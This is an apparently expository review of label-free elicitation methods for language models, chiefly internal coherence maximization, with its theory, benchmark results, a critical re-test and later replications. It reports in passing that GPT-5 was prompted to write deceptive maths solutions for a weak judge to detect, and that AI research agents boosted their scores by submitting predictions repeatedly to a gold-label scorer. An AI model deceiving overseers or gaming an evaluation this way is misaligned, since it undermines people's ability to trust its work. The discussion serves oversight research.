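T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n)).

In the first round the temperature T is 10, so the search accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time. It accepts the same drop 6% of the time by round 100 and 2% by round 1,000, when T is still about 1.3. No realistic search would last long enough for T to reach its minimum of 0.01.

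This tolerance for lower scores matters because P(D) is a sum of terms that are never positive. Each new item therefore lowers the score unless its label makes the existing labels easier to predict by enough to offset the item's own term. A large α magnifies this drop, which fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large α usually produced better labels but often made the search reject new ones.

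With 128 items to label, the search took on average 2.0 rounds per item on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on the maths benchmark. A round can take a lot of computation, because changing one label changes the prompt for all the others and the model has to predict each of them again.

### Replacing the prompt with fine-tuning

All the labelled items have to fit into one prompt, so the method does not work for long texts. It also labels items one at a time. The revised paper therefore adds a variant for larger datasets, which measures mutual predictability by fine-tuning a model on the other labels instead of putting them in a prompt.

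Following this exactly with 5,000 items would take far too much compute, because it would require fine-tuning 5,000 models, each on all the labels but one. The variant instead divides the data at random into parts called *folds*, keeping items that could contradict one another in the same fold. With ten folds, it fine-tunes ten models, each on nine of the folds, and each model relabels the fold left out of its training. The variant then merges the new labels, fine-tunes the model on all of them, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

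The repair step is also simpler. In each group of related items, the procedure finds the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to agree with it. If the model is 95% sure that response A is better than B and 60% sure that B is better than A, the procedure labels the second claim False.

This version differs from the original in more than technique. It never compares scores and has no temperature. It also starts by having the model label the entire dataset, although Wen and colleagues had found that the original search often got stuck when it started from zero-shot predictions for every item. The variant relies on repeated relabelling to move away from those initial labels. It resembles pseudo-labelling, an older method that trains a model on its own predictions, except that no model relabels items it has just trained on.

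The published procedure starts each round with the model produced by the previous one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related procedure that starts every round from the original model. The paper warns that training on top of the previous round's model usually leads to *model collapse*, in which a model degrades as it learns from its own output.

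### Taking the method apart

To test how much the starting labels matter, Wen and colleagues ran the search on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small base model from Meta, starting from gold labels, random labels or labels that were all wrong. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as gold labels, with slightly more variation between runs. Wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately. If the search only spread its starting labels to the other items, wrong labels should have ruined its accuracy, so most of the information must come from the model.

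The effect of removing the consistency term varied greatly by task. On TruthfulQA the results were only moderately worse because the search rarely gave every example the same label, but on Alpaca it almost always did. Wen and colleagues say that without the term, the best runs are often as good as before, but the runs vary more. They conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success, and that the consistency rules mainly prevent the search from giving every example the same label. As with CCS, logical consistency contributes less than one might expect.

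Wen and colleagues also tested whether a model would do as well on these benchmarks with any labels that were mostly right. They added random errors to correct labels until those labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. With the labels as examples in the prompt, the model always did substantially better with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

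Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this comparison on four datasets about the values of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. They used ICM to label examples for each group, then scrambled the labels at random until they were less coherent but still within half a percentage point of their original accuracy. The scrambled labels lowered the model's accuracy by about eight points on two datasets of survey questions, and by less on the other two. On GlobalOpinionQA, which asks for a country's most common answer to a survey question, the model did no better with scrambled labels than with no examples.

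This is good evidence that scattered errors do more harm than errors that fit a pattern, at least when the labels serve as examples in a prompt. A model that sees a few related mistakes may still recognise the kind of answer it should give, which random mistakes make harder. Coherent errors may still do harm, though. If the labels describe a country's opinions consistently but wrongly, the model may repeat the mistake on new questions. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Shi Feng worked on both and on the theory by Qiu and colleagues.

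Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's examples made OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model they tried, perform worse than zero-shot on three of the four datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM gave no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and lowered accuracy for Brazil. They suspect that the method does worst for groups that appear less often in the training text. The score can help here, because the model is unsure about a question when the other labels predict its label poorly. Asking people about those questions worked substantially better than collecting the same number of human labels on arbitrary questions.

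### Why coherent labels might be accurate

None of this explains why labels that predict one another should also be right. Qiu and colleagues offer a theory. They imagine a complete list of answers, one to each question, and define its *coherence* as

χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where each answer aₙ is conditional only on the answers before it. If the order of the questions makes no difference, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give the whole list. Order makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and it makes some difference to a language model.

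Their example has two questions, which sauce a person puts on burgers and which on fries. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both. It assigns 17.5% to each of four other combinations, which pair mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise is then the least likely answer to each question separately, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for each of the other four.

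ICM's score gives the same result in this case. Anyone who puts mayonnaise on burgers also puts it on fries, so each answer predicts the other perfectly and the pair scores 0. Knowing that someone uses ketchup leaves two equally likely options for the burger, so mustard and ketchup score −2 in the same units.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both. The coherence of this pair of answers falls to −6.6, compared with −2.0 for mustard and ketchup, but its mutual predictability is still 0, the highest possible. ICM's score doesn't include how unlikely a set of answers was to begin with, so in principle it can favour a rare view whose parts strongly predict one another. This matters less with many questions, because the initial improbability lowers coherence only once, while the gains from predictability add up. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures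 to choose similar answers when a modest number of examples is enough to predict the next one.

The link to accuracy comes from data compression. The negative of the coherence is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's predictions. Answers that follow from a few shared principles need few bits, and each unrelated exception needs more. Learning theory has long favoured rules with short descriptions, because they are less likely to fit the training examples by luck. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for someone who has N labelled examples and chooses the answers that best combine a fit to those labels with high coherence. With probability 1 − δ,

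accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ(true answers) + log₂ e.

The guarantee is stronger when the true answers are more coherent according to the model, but it can be very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the model gives each true answer a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones. The coherence of the truth is then −152, and G is about 305. With 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 21%, while random guessing would achieve 50%.

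Their main theorem is that, within this family of methods, the model whose predictions are closest to the process that generated the data gives the best guarantee. They argue that in practice this is a large pretrained model. They note that the theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases, and that another method might do better on ordinary ones, though they have not run that comparison.

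There is a larger gap between these results and ICM, which has no labels for its task. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretraining text plays the part of the labelled examples. They prove that, for an idealised learner, the coherence of the new answers given earlier training already includes how well those answers agree with that training. They only conjecture that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to learning from labels with a preference for short descriptions. The conjecture holds only if the number of unlabelled questions is in the right proportion to the earlier training data, and their argument for it uses two unproven approximations, one of which is that a model's total training loss is roughly proportional to its errors.

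According to the theory, self-improvement should fail unless the true answers are more coherent than the average list of answers the model would produce. The true answers don't have to be the model's most likely answer to every question, so the method can correct individual mistakes. If the condition does not hold, Qiu and colleagues expect that the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. They think this is unlikely for something like a conspiracy theory, because it would contradict much of the pretraining text and so have low coherence.

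But the condition only requires the truth to be more coherent than the average list of answers. The search picks the most coherent list, so the truth has to be more coherent than every alternative. Suppose the true answers have a coherence of −100, an average list −150, and a list of popular misconceptions −80. The condition holds, but the search still returns the misconceptions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the model's training determines a single best set of answers.

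Their experiments give the theory some support. They took Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and had it repeatedly answer 100 grade-school maths problems using its own answers to other problems as examples. Across 100 runs, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on these problems and from about 30% to 40% on problems outside the set. But the typical run peaked at 45.9% before falling back. Some of that peak is luck, since the figure uses each run's best point separately, but Qiu and colleagues also describe a real problem of *overoptimization*, in which pushing coherence further makes the answers worse. They suggest stopping early, but deciding when to stop requires some way to measure accuracy.

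Another experiment shows that coherence can select for a shared style instead of truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 16 questions, 12 of them scientific and four from people with emotional troubles. After 2,048 rounds it was answering the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones, so its answers had become more coherent without becoming better. Its account of photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say that they chose the set-up where the effect was clearest, and that results from two others were less consistent. They measured style, not correctness, so the experiment doesn't show the method reaching false answers.

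A third test used coherence to check another model's answers. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, when asked, wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion weights judged them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it looked at solutions one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when Qiu and colleagues measured how much the solutions to about five related problems helped to predict one another. This is encouraging for weak overseers, but GPT-5 was asked to deceive, and the researchers say it's unclear whether the same signal would catch a model that deceives without being asked.

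### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Around the time that ICM appeared, other researchers were training models without labels by rewarding them for being confident. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues describe a method called Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). The model writes out solutions to problems, and reinforcement learning favours those it wrote with the most certainty, averaged over the words or pieces of words. Shivam Agarwal and colleagues (2025) worked on *entropy minimization*, which trains a model to make its predictions less spread out. Entropy is

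H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The entropy of a model's answer is 1 bit when the model is split evenly between two answers and 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 99%. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), that study was the first to use entropy minimization after a language model's pretraining, and it did little to explain why the technique works.

The reported gains are substantial. On mathematical reasoning, Intuitor matched reinforcement learning that used correct answers, and it sometimes generalized better to writing code and following instructions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains from entropy minimization across several model families and five benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from models that initially scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so part of the improvement was probably in how they formatted answers,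 not in their reasoning.

Wen and colleagues say that studies of this kind focus on mathematics and programming, and on particular Qwen base models. They also cite evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of Qwen models, so that even random rewards raised their scores. Random rewards did not raise the scores of Llama models. A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that confidence caused the improvement.

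A confidence reward differs from ICM mainly in that it scores each answer by itself, so a model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer receives a high reward for it. ICM scores a label by how well the model can predict it from the labels on other questions, which can overturn an answer that the model would confidently give if asked directly. In the sauce example, training for confidence on each question separately would push the model towards mustard or ketchup, while coherence would lead it to answer mayonnaise to both. ICM does not protect against the model being wrong about many related questions in the same way, because each error makes the others easier to predict.

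*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average certainty keeps improving a model's reasoning as training continues. It proposes a reward that compares the certainty of each response with that of other responses, and applies this reward selectively.

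## Results against human-supervised training

Wen and colleagues announced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in June 2025. They claimed that it matched training on gold labels on three benchmarks and outperformed training on crowdsourced human labels. They also claimed that an assistant trained with ICM outperformed one trained with human supervision. The revised paper weakened the claim about the assistant, and a re-test in January 2026 found that much simpler methods come close to ICM's benchmark results.

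### What the method has to beat

The labels used in human-supervised training vary widely in quality. Gold labels are the hardest to beat, because researchers also score the test questions against the benchmark's reference answers. A label-free method that matches training on gold labels has reached about the best score that the same number of labels could give.

Each of Alpaca's human labels comes from a single crowdworker, while its gold labels are majority votes, which makes the human labels easier to beat. A model trained on single opinions learns each annotator's mistakes and preferences along with any standard they share. If ICM does better, the model's own concept of a helpful answer predicts the majority vote better than training on one person's opinion per question does. This wouldn't show that the model judges helpfulness better than careful people do.

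Production-grade labels are the labels Anthropic used to train its released Claude models. The researchers describe them as high-quality labels on complex examples. A reward model trained on them clearly outperformed one trained on Alpaca, so production-grade labels are harder to beat than crowdworkers' labels.

The gold labels on GSM8K, which here tests whether the model can tell if a proposed solution to a grade-school maths problem is correct, come partly from other models. In weak-to-strong experiments, a smaller model produces all the training labels. Outperforming a small model's labels may be unremarkable, so researchers usually report how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the gold-supervised score a method closes.

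### Accuracy on the benchmarks

The three benchmark experiments used base models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for Alpaca and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The training sets had 2,560 items each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 2,048 for Alpaca. A fourth experiment asked the model to predict the gender of a blog's author. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the zero-shot scores are approximate.

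| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold labels) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |
| Author's gender | 65 | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 (gold labels) |

ICM scored within about a point of gold labels wherever the table compares the two. The GSM8K test had 2,971 items and the TruthfulQA test 1,000, so each score has a sampling error of just under a point, and the difference is too small to show that gold labels were better. On Alpaca, ICM beat the human labels by 2.5 points. This lead is less certain than the close match with gold labels, because the test had only 933 items and each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

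ICM closed about 96% of the gap between the zero-shot and gold-label scores on GSM8K, or (77.0 − 48) / (78.1 − 48), and about 97% on TruthfulQA. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) closed 63% on GSM8K and 9% on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, CCS was hardly better than guessing, even though the researchers scored each probe under whichever of the two interpretations of its output was more accurate. They also report that CCS's accuracy varied a lot with the layer the probe read.

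These CCS scores are a poor guide to how the two approaches compare in general. A commenter on the forum post about ICM tried the same idea on activations, searching for labels such that a probe trained on some of the questions could predict the labels of the rest. With 100 unlabelled training questions and the first settings he tried, this recovered nearly all of the gap on several standard datasets for truth probes, but it failed on a dataset of news topics. In follow-up work, CCS did roughly as well as this more elaborate probe, perhaps because both methods favour directions that separate the activations into two widely spaced groups. So the tasks and the use of activations instead of text may explain as much of the gap between CCS and ICM in the table as mutual predictability does.

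A model could also score well on public benchmarks because it had seen the answers during pretraining. The researchers could not search Llama's training text, but they argue that contamination is unlikely because zero-shot scores were close to guessing and because they had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks. The first reason is weak. A base model may fail zero-shot because it doesn't recognise what kind of answer the prompt calls for, even if it has the ability to answer or has memorised the answers.

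### Predicting an author's gender

Human labels are not bad on any of the three benchmarks, so the 2025 paper also included a task that people do poorly. The model reads two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and decides which the man wrote. The posts come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection that records each author's gender, so there are reliable answers that don't depend on annotators' judgment.

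The researchers hired five annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, but they were right only about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% reached with gold labels. ICM clearly beat human supervision in this case because the model could do a task that the annotators did barely better than guessing.

The later re-test makes the result less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on this task, ten points above the original figure, and about 78% with gold-labelled examples in the prompt. They aren't sure why their zero-shot figure is higher, but suspect the prompt format. By their measurements, the zero-shot model already beats the annotators by 15 points, and gold labels add only three more. The task still shows that a model can be better than its overseers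 at something, but it leaves an elicitation method little room to improve on zero-shot prompting.

The 2025 study also tried a task on which ICM should fail, judging poems by an overseer's arbitrary preference for ones about the sun. Nothing in the model identifies that preference as the one to apply, and ICM did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues list among the method's limitations that it can't elicit a concept that isn't *salient*, or prominent, to the pretrained model. Only labels or instructions could tell the model about such a preference.

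### Training an assistant

The assistant experiments replaced the human rankings in reinforcement learning from human feedback with labels from ICM. ICM labelled pairs of responses from the data Anthropic uses for its released models, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way with the human labels.

In the first version of the paper, the reward models were based on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the label-free one was right on 75.0% of the comparisons and the human-supervised one on 72.2%. The assistants were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each trained for 20,000 episodes. The assistant trained without labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

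The released Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. By the formula that links reward scores to preferences, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points and a 92% win rate to a lead of 2.4, so dropping the human labels closed about a sixth of the gap to the released model. The researchers attribute the gap to the released model's much longer training on much more data, with a reward model based on the newer Haiku. They also say that using an older model for the reward model than for the assistant was an oversight.

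The revised paper repeats the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model. The assistant trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This is still notable, since production-grade labels are expensive, but it is weaker than the original claim that the assistant "outperforms" its counterpart. Anthropic's announcement still presents the earlier Haiku result.

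The revised paper also gives a fuller comparison of the reward models. With 512 unlabelled pairs, ICM's average accuracy on RewardBench was 63% for a reward model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 74% for one based on Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs it was 69% and 79%. How these scores compare with human supervision depends on how many labels people supplied:

- Against 512 human labels, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs was better by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. The researchers defend the unequal numbers on the ground that unlabelled pairs are cheap and human labels may not be.
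- Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly better on Haiku and worse on Sonnet.

Much of the difference on Sonnet came from two hard parts of RewardBench, one on chat and one on maths. Most reward models were close to guessing on these, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

The more capable model gained more from human labels, which is awkward for the main argument for label-free methods, that human labels should matter less as models become more capable. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers still expect label-free methods to win once models are far better than people at the tasks. They explain the result by saying that ICM is limited by what a model can already do, while good labels can add to it. That also fits the assistant's lower scores on maths and coding, since a base model can probably judge a solution to a grade-school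 problem but often can't judge harder maths or code.

The assistants were judged by a reward model from Anthropic's production training rather than by people. In the first version, this was the model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A win therefore means that an answer resembles those overseers have preferred. The judge would probably favor some of the same qualities as the human-supervised assistant, whose labels came from similar data, so a tie for the unsupervised assistant would be slightly more impressive. But the judge is also likely to miss errors that human raters miss, and such errors would inflate an assistant's chat score more than its other scores.

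### Much simpler methods come close

In January 2026 Shrivastava and colleagues published a re-test of ICM, partly funded through Anthropic's fellowship programme, to find out which parts of the method produced its results. ICM begins with a few randomly labelled examples, uses its own predictions as further examples, tends to settle confident answers before doubtful ones, repairs contradictions, and searches for labels that predict one another. They built simple methods from the first four parts and left out the search. They used the same datasets as the 2025 paper and similar settings.

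The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random, half True and half False. The labels carry no information about the task, but this closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many gold-labelled examples, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about ten points, to about 61%, and more did not help. Adding gold-labelled examples kept raising accuracy until it reached about 68% with 16 examples.

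Random labels can help because a base model has to infer from the prompt what sort of text comes next. A few examples ending in True or False show it the format, and the claims in them show it what kind of judgment to make. On Alpaca, the model needed little else. Part of the effect that the 2025 paper attributed to good labels therefore came from having examples at all. On the gender task, however, random labels made accuracy clearly worse than zero-shot.

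In the next method, bootstrapping, the model answers some questions zero-shot, and eight of its answers, balanced between True and False, become examples for a new set of questions. Those predictions then serve as examples in a prompt of 128 for answering the test questions. For fine-tuning, the researchers used a prompt of 32 examples instead, trained the model on 512 of its own predictions at a time, and used the updated model to label the next 512. Further rounds added at most a point or two. Choosing only the most confident predictions as examples made little lasting difference.

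The last component is consistency, which plays a larger role here than in the CCS loss. The consistency rule is much like the repair step in ICM's fine-tuning variant. For two contradictory claims in Alpaca, it labels the one the model is more confident in True and the other False, so a general tendency to say True cancels out. In GSM8K, it accepts the solution the model is most confident in and every solution with the same final answer, and rejects the rest. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions made consistent this way nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels on both datasets, with no examples in the prompt and no bootstrapping.

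The table shows how much of the gap to gold labels the two main methods recovered. The ranges cover the different datasets:

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The re-test does not refute the idea that coherent labels are good labels. In bootstrapping, the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one, which tends to make the labels predict one another even though nothing measures this. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, simple bootstrapping approximates a mild form of the search for coherent answers (Tianyi Qiu worked on both papers). The re-test does show that ICM's compute-heavy search adds little on these datasets. The commenter who had tried the probe version reached the same view after mentoring the follow-up work. He added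 a note to his earlier praise saying he was now more sceptical that mutual predictability explained the results.

Another commenter who was replicating ICM also credited consistency, along with the words in the prompt that name the task, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness". If that is right, the overseer gives more guidance than the term "label-free" suggests, because by naming the task they indicate which of its concepts the model should apply.

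### Faults in the original tests

The re-test also found problems with the way the original experiments were run.

One problem was a stray space at the end of each prompt. In Llama models, a space is usually part of the next word's token, so a prompt that ends in a space is unusual text unless a number comes next. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when a space was added, it continued with a distance in kilometres. The extra space also made numbers the most likely continuation in the True-or-False tasks.

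Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels more. The space probably lowered ICM's own scores in the 2025 paper too, so removing it would not necessarily reduce ICM's lead. The comparison in the re-test is uneven because it used the corrected prompt for the simple methods but took ICM's scores from the original paper.

The low zero-shot scores matter more when results are given as a share of the gap between zero-shot and gold-label scores. In the original figures for the gender task, that gap was about 15 points, and ICM closed nearly all of it. In the re-test the gap is three points, so a one-point difference is a third of the gap instead of about a fifteenth.

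The fault in TruthfulQA is more serious. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rule in use depended on the gold labels and differed from the one Wen and colleagues had described. The rule required answers with the same gold label to receive the same label, and answers with different gold labels to receive different ones.

The rule doesn't specify which answers are true, but it greatly limits how the model can label them. If a question has six proposed answers, some true and some false, the rule reduces the number of possible labellings from 64 to two, because the label the model gives one answer determines the other five.

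One question in the re-test asks for the largest city in Europe that isn't a national capital. Four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same gold label. A model may be unsure about Saint Petersburg but know that London and Rome are capitals. Since all four answers must be labelled alike, its knowledge about London determines the label for Saint Petersburg. If the model judged each answer separately, it might get Saint Petersburg wrong.

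ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA isn't fully label-free, because its consistency rule leaks label information, and it is unclear how much of the score depends on that leak. Removing the consistency term made ICM's results on this benchmark only moderately worse, which suggests that most of its accuracy came from the model rather than the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule in their methods to keep the results comparable, so their figures for consistency on TruthfulQA may also be inflated. GSM8K and Alpaca do not have this problem, because checking whether two final answers differ or two rankings contradict each other doesn't require labels.

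In their re-test, Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce ICM's labels, using the ICM researchers' published code and settings that those researchers confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at its best point would give a good score, but an overseer without labels doesn't know when that is.

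ICM also turned out to need a lot of compute. The first version of the 2025 paper reported its count of search rounds as forward passes (single runs of the model on one prompt). The revision calls them iterations, which is a large correction because each round takes one pass for every label found so far. Labelling n items therefore takes at least n/2 forward passes per item on average, or about n²/2 in total, which is about 33,000 for 256 items and more than three million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four Nvidia H200 processors to label 256 items with the 70-billion-weight Llama model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. The fine-tuning variant of ICM avoids much of this computation, but the re-test did not examine it.

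### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

The 2025 experiments trained models on about 2,000 to 2,600 items. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many gold-labelled examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their comparison with about 30,000. With the larger training sets, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten points. The simple label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some of them collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data, as the model trained on its own labels. Fixing the labels once at the start prevented the collapse but did not raise scores above those with small training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. It might do better, though there is no clear reason in the method to expect this.

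The simplest explanation is that ICM matched training on around 2,000 gold labels because that many labels did little more than elicit abilities the model already had, which label-free methods can also do. On this explanation, training on 30,000 gold labels also taught the model something new.

This changes what "matches gold labels" means. The supervised ceiling rises as researchers add more gold labels. On GSM8K, ICM scores 77.0%, which is 96% of the way from zero-shot to the ceiling of 78.1%. If the ceiling rose by ten points, the same score would be only about 72% of the way. The result with Claude 4 Sonnet fits this account, since 5,000 human labels were enough for the reward model to surpass ICM.

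Two things complicate the explanation. First, the collapse shows that some label-free methods fail on large datasets because their errors build up, which is a fault of the training procedure and not evidence about what the model knows. Second, what a model learns from 30,000 labels isn't necessarily a general skill. In Alpaca, it might be the labelers' taste. The labels would then be teaching the model something an overseer might want, but not better judgment.

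The model might also learn regularities of the benchmark. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes several that AI agents found while trying to improve weak-to-strong training. On a maths dataset, the most common final answer to a problem was often the right one. On a coding dataset, the agents grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and found that some groups had many more correct solutions than others. A model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of labels could pick up similar cues. Finding out whether it had learned maths or the dataset's regularities would require testing it on problems from elsewhere, but the re-test used only the benchmarks' own test questions.

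Knowing whether a model already has an ability helps an overseer choose between training it on human labels and training it on its own. If the model has the ability and only needs to be shown which of its abilities to use, a few examples and a consistency rule may work as well as thousands of human labels. If it lacks the ability, its own labels can't supply it. But on a task nobody can check, the overseer has no gold labels to measure the gap between the two methods and can't tell which case applies.

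### Replications and replies

Researchers have since run ICM on new tasks, with better luck than the re-test had. In the study of group values by Mahbub and colleagues, ICM's examples led Llama 3.1 70B to accuracies within a point of those with gold labels on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | ICM | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | A country's most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
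| OpinionQA | The survey answers of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which response a type of user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |

On a fourth dataset, the model wrote answers to political questions, and another model scored them from 0 to 5 for how well they represented a political group. ICM scored 4.29, compared with 4.44 for gold labels.

The match was weaker on smaller models. Across six models and four datasets, ICM equalled or beat gold labels in only a minority of the 24 combinations. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest Llama model fully matched gold labels, and the others recovered about half to two-thirds of the gain. Unusually, the gold labels in this study record what most members of a group answered. ICM's success here is evidence that a model can predict what people think, which is different from knowing what is true. Critics of CCS worried that a label-free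 method might find such predictions by mistake.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, who had no part in developing ICM, applied it to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). One of their datasets, Norm Bank, consists of crowdsourced verdicts on everyday claims, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They sampled 2,024 items because ICM takes a lot of compute, and tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on every model, and more accurate than those from the assistant versions of the same models, with or without human-labelled examples. On three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

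That last comparison changes both the labels and the starting model. The researchers fine-tuned base models on ICM's labels but, according to their description of the baselines, fine-tuned assistant versions on the human labels. The small advantage could therefore come from the starting model. Results were more mixed on ETHICS, a dataset of scenarios under several theories of morality. On commonsense moral judgments, ICM raised the 8-billion-weight Llama from 65% to 86% and a Mistral model from 67% to 96%. On judgments about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, the 8-billion-weight Llama and the Mistral model rose only to 60%, and the largest Llama rose from 76% to 82%. Fine-tuning on human labels did better than ICM's labels alone, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed most of the gap.

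Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that people of some group have a particular human right, such as equal pay. ICM failed on 4.1% of them, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for assistants. They take this as evidence that ICM brings out values the models already hold. But a model passes by affirming the right, so the correct answer is presumably True nearly every time. Mutual predictability favours uniform labels, which is at least as plausible an explanation and could produce this result whatever the model represents about rights.

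The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, whose first author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the work on ICM. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences. One was a form of label-free elicitation based on zero-shot predictions. The other three used labels from a model with 0.5 billion weights, and the model being trained had 4 billion. The best method recovered 23% of the gap in performance between the small model and the larger model trained on correct labels, and most methods recovered about 20% across the tests. The researchers had chosen hard datasets and removed items that a model could solve from memory. The label-free method wasn't ICM itself, but the same kind of method had looked nearly perfect on Alpaca.

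The AI agents then closed 97% of the gap on the same dataset in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which closed 93%, used CCS. It trained CCS probes on the larger model's activations, chose between the two readings of each probe by how often each agreed with the small model's labels, and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the labels agreed. It then adjusted the model to give confident and opposite verdicts when the order of two responses was swapped. Here consistency supplemented imperfect labels, and the labels identified which side was true, which CCS can't do.

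These scores should be discounted because information from the gold labels reached the agents indirectly. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they used the scores to improve their methods. When the researchers tried one of the agents' other leading methods on a helpfulness dataset with Anthropic's production training and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

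The ICM researchers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the re-test. In an undated forum discussion of a different subject, Wen said that label-free and weakly supervised elicitation "definitely have the potential" to work on tasks beyond human ability. He distinguished elicitation from *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising a system whose work people can't judge.

Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to draw out superhuman knowledge. They note that every test in the re-test was close to ideal, with about half the answers true, an objective answer to each question, and no other feature of the data more prominent than the right answer. In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues reported in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that no method they tried was reliably accurate on more realistic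 data.

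## When truth is not the most salient feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) introduces datasets that each lack one of the three properties that make standard benchmarks nearly ideal for label-free methods.

They think an overseer's real data would often lack all three. Questions that people can't check may contain features that a model picks up more readily than truth, and people may not know those features are there. Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. Some research questions are too vague or too hard for the model to answer with confidence.

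### The methods

For each task, the researchers assumed that an overseer has a base model, unlabelled questions from the task, and labelled questions from a much easier task. They used Llama 3.1 8B for most tests and Llama 3.1 70B for some. The model had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | Where its answers come from | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The model's preference between two answer words | None |
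| Random few-shot | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
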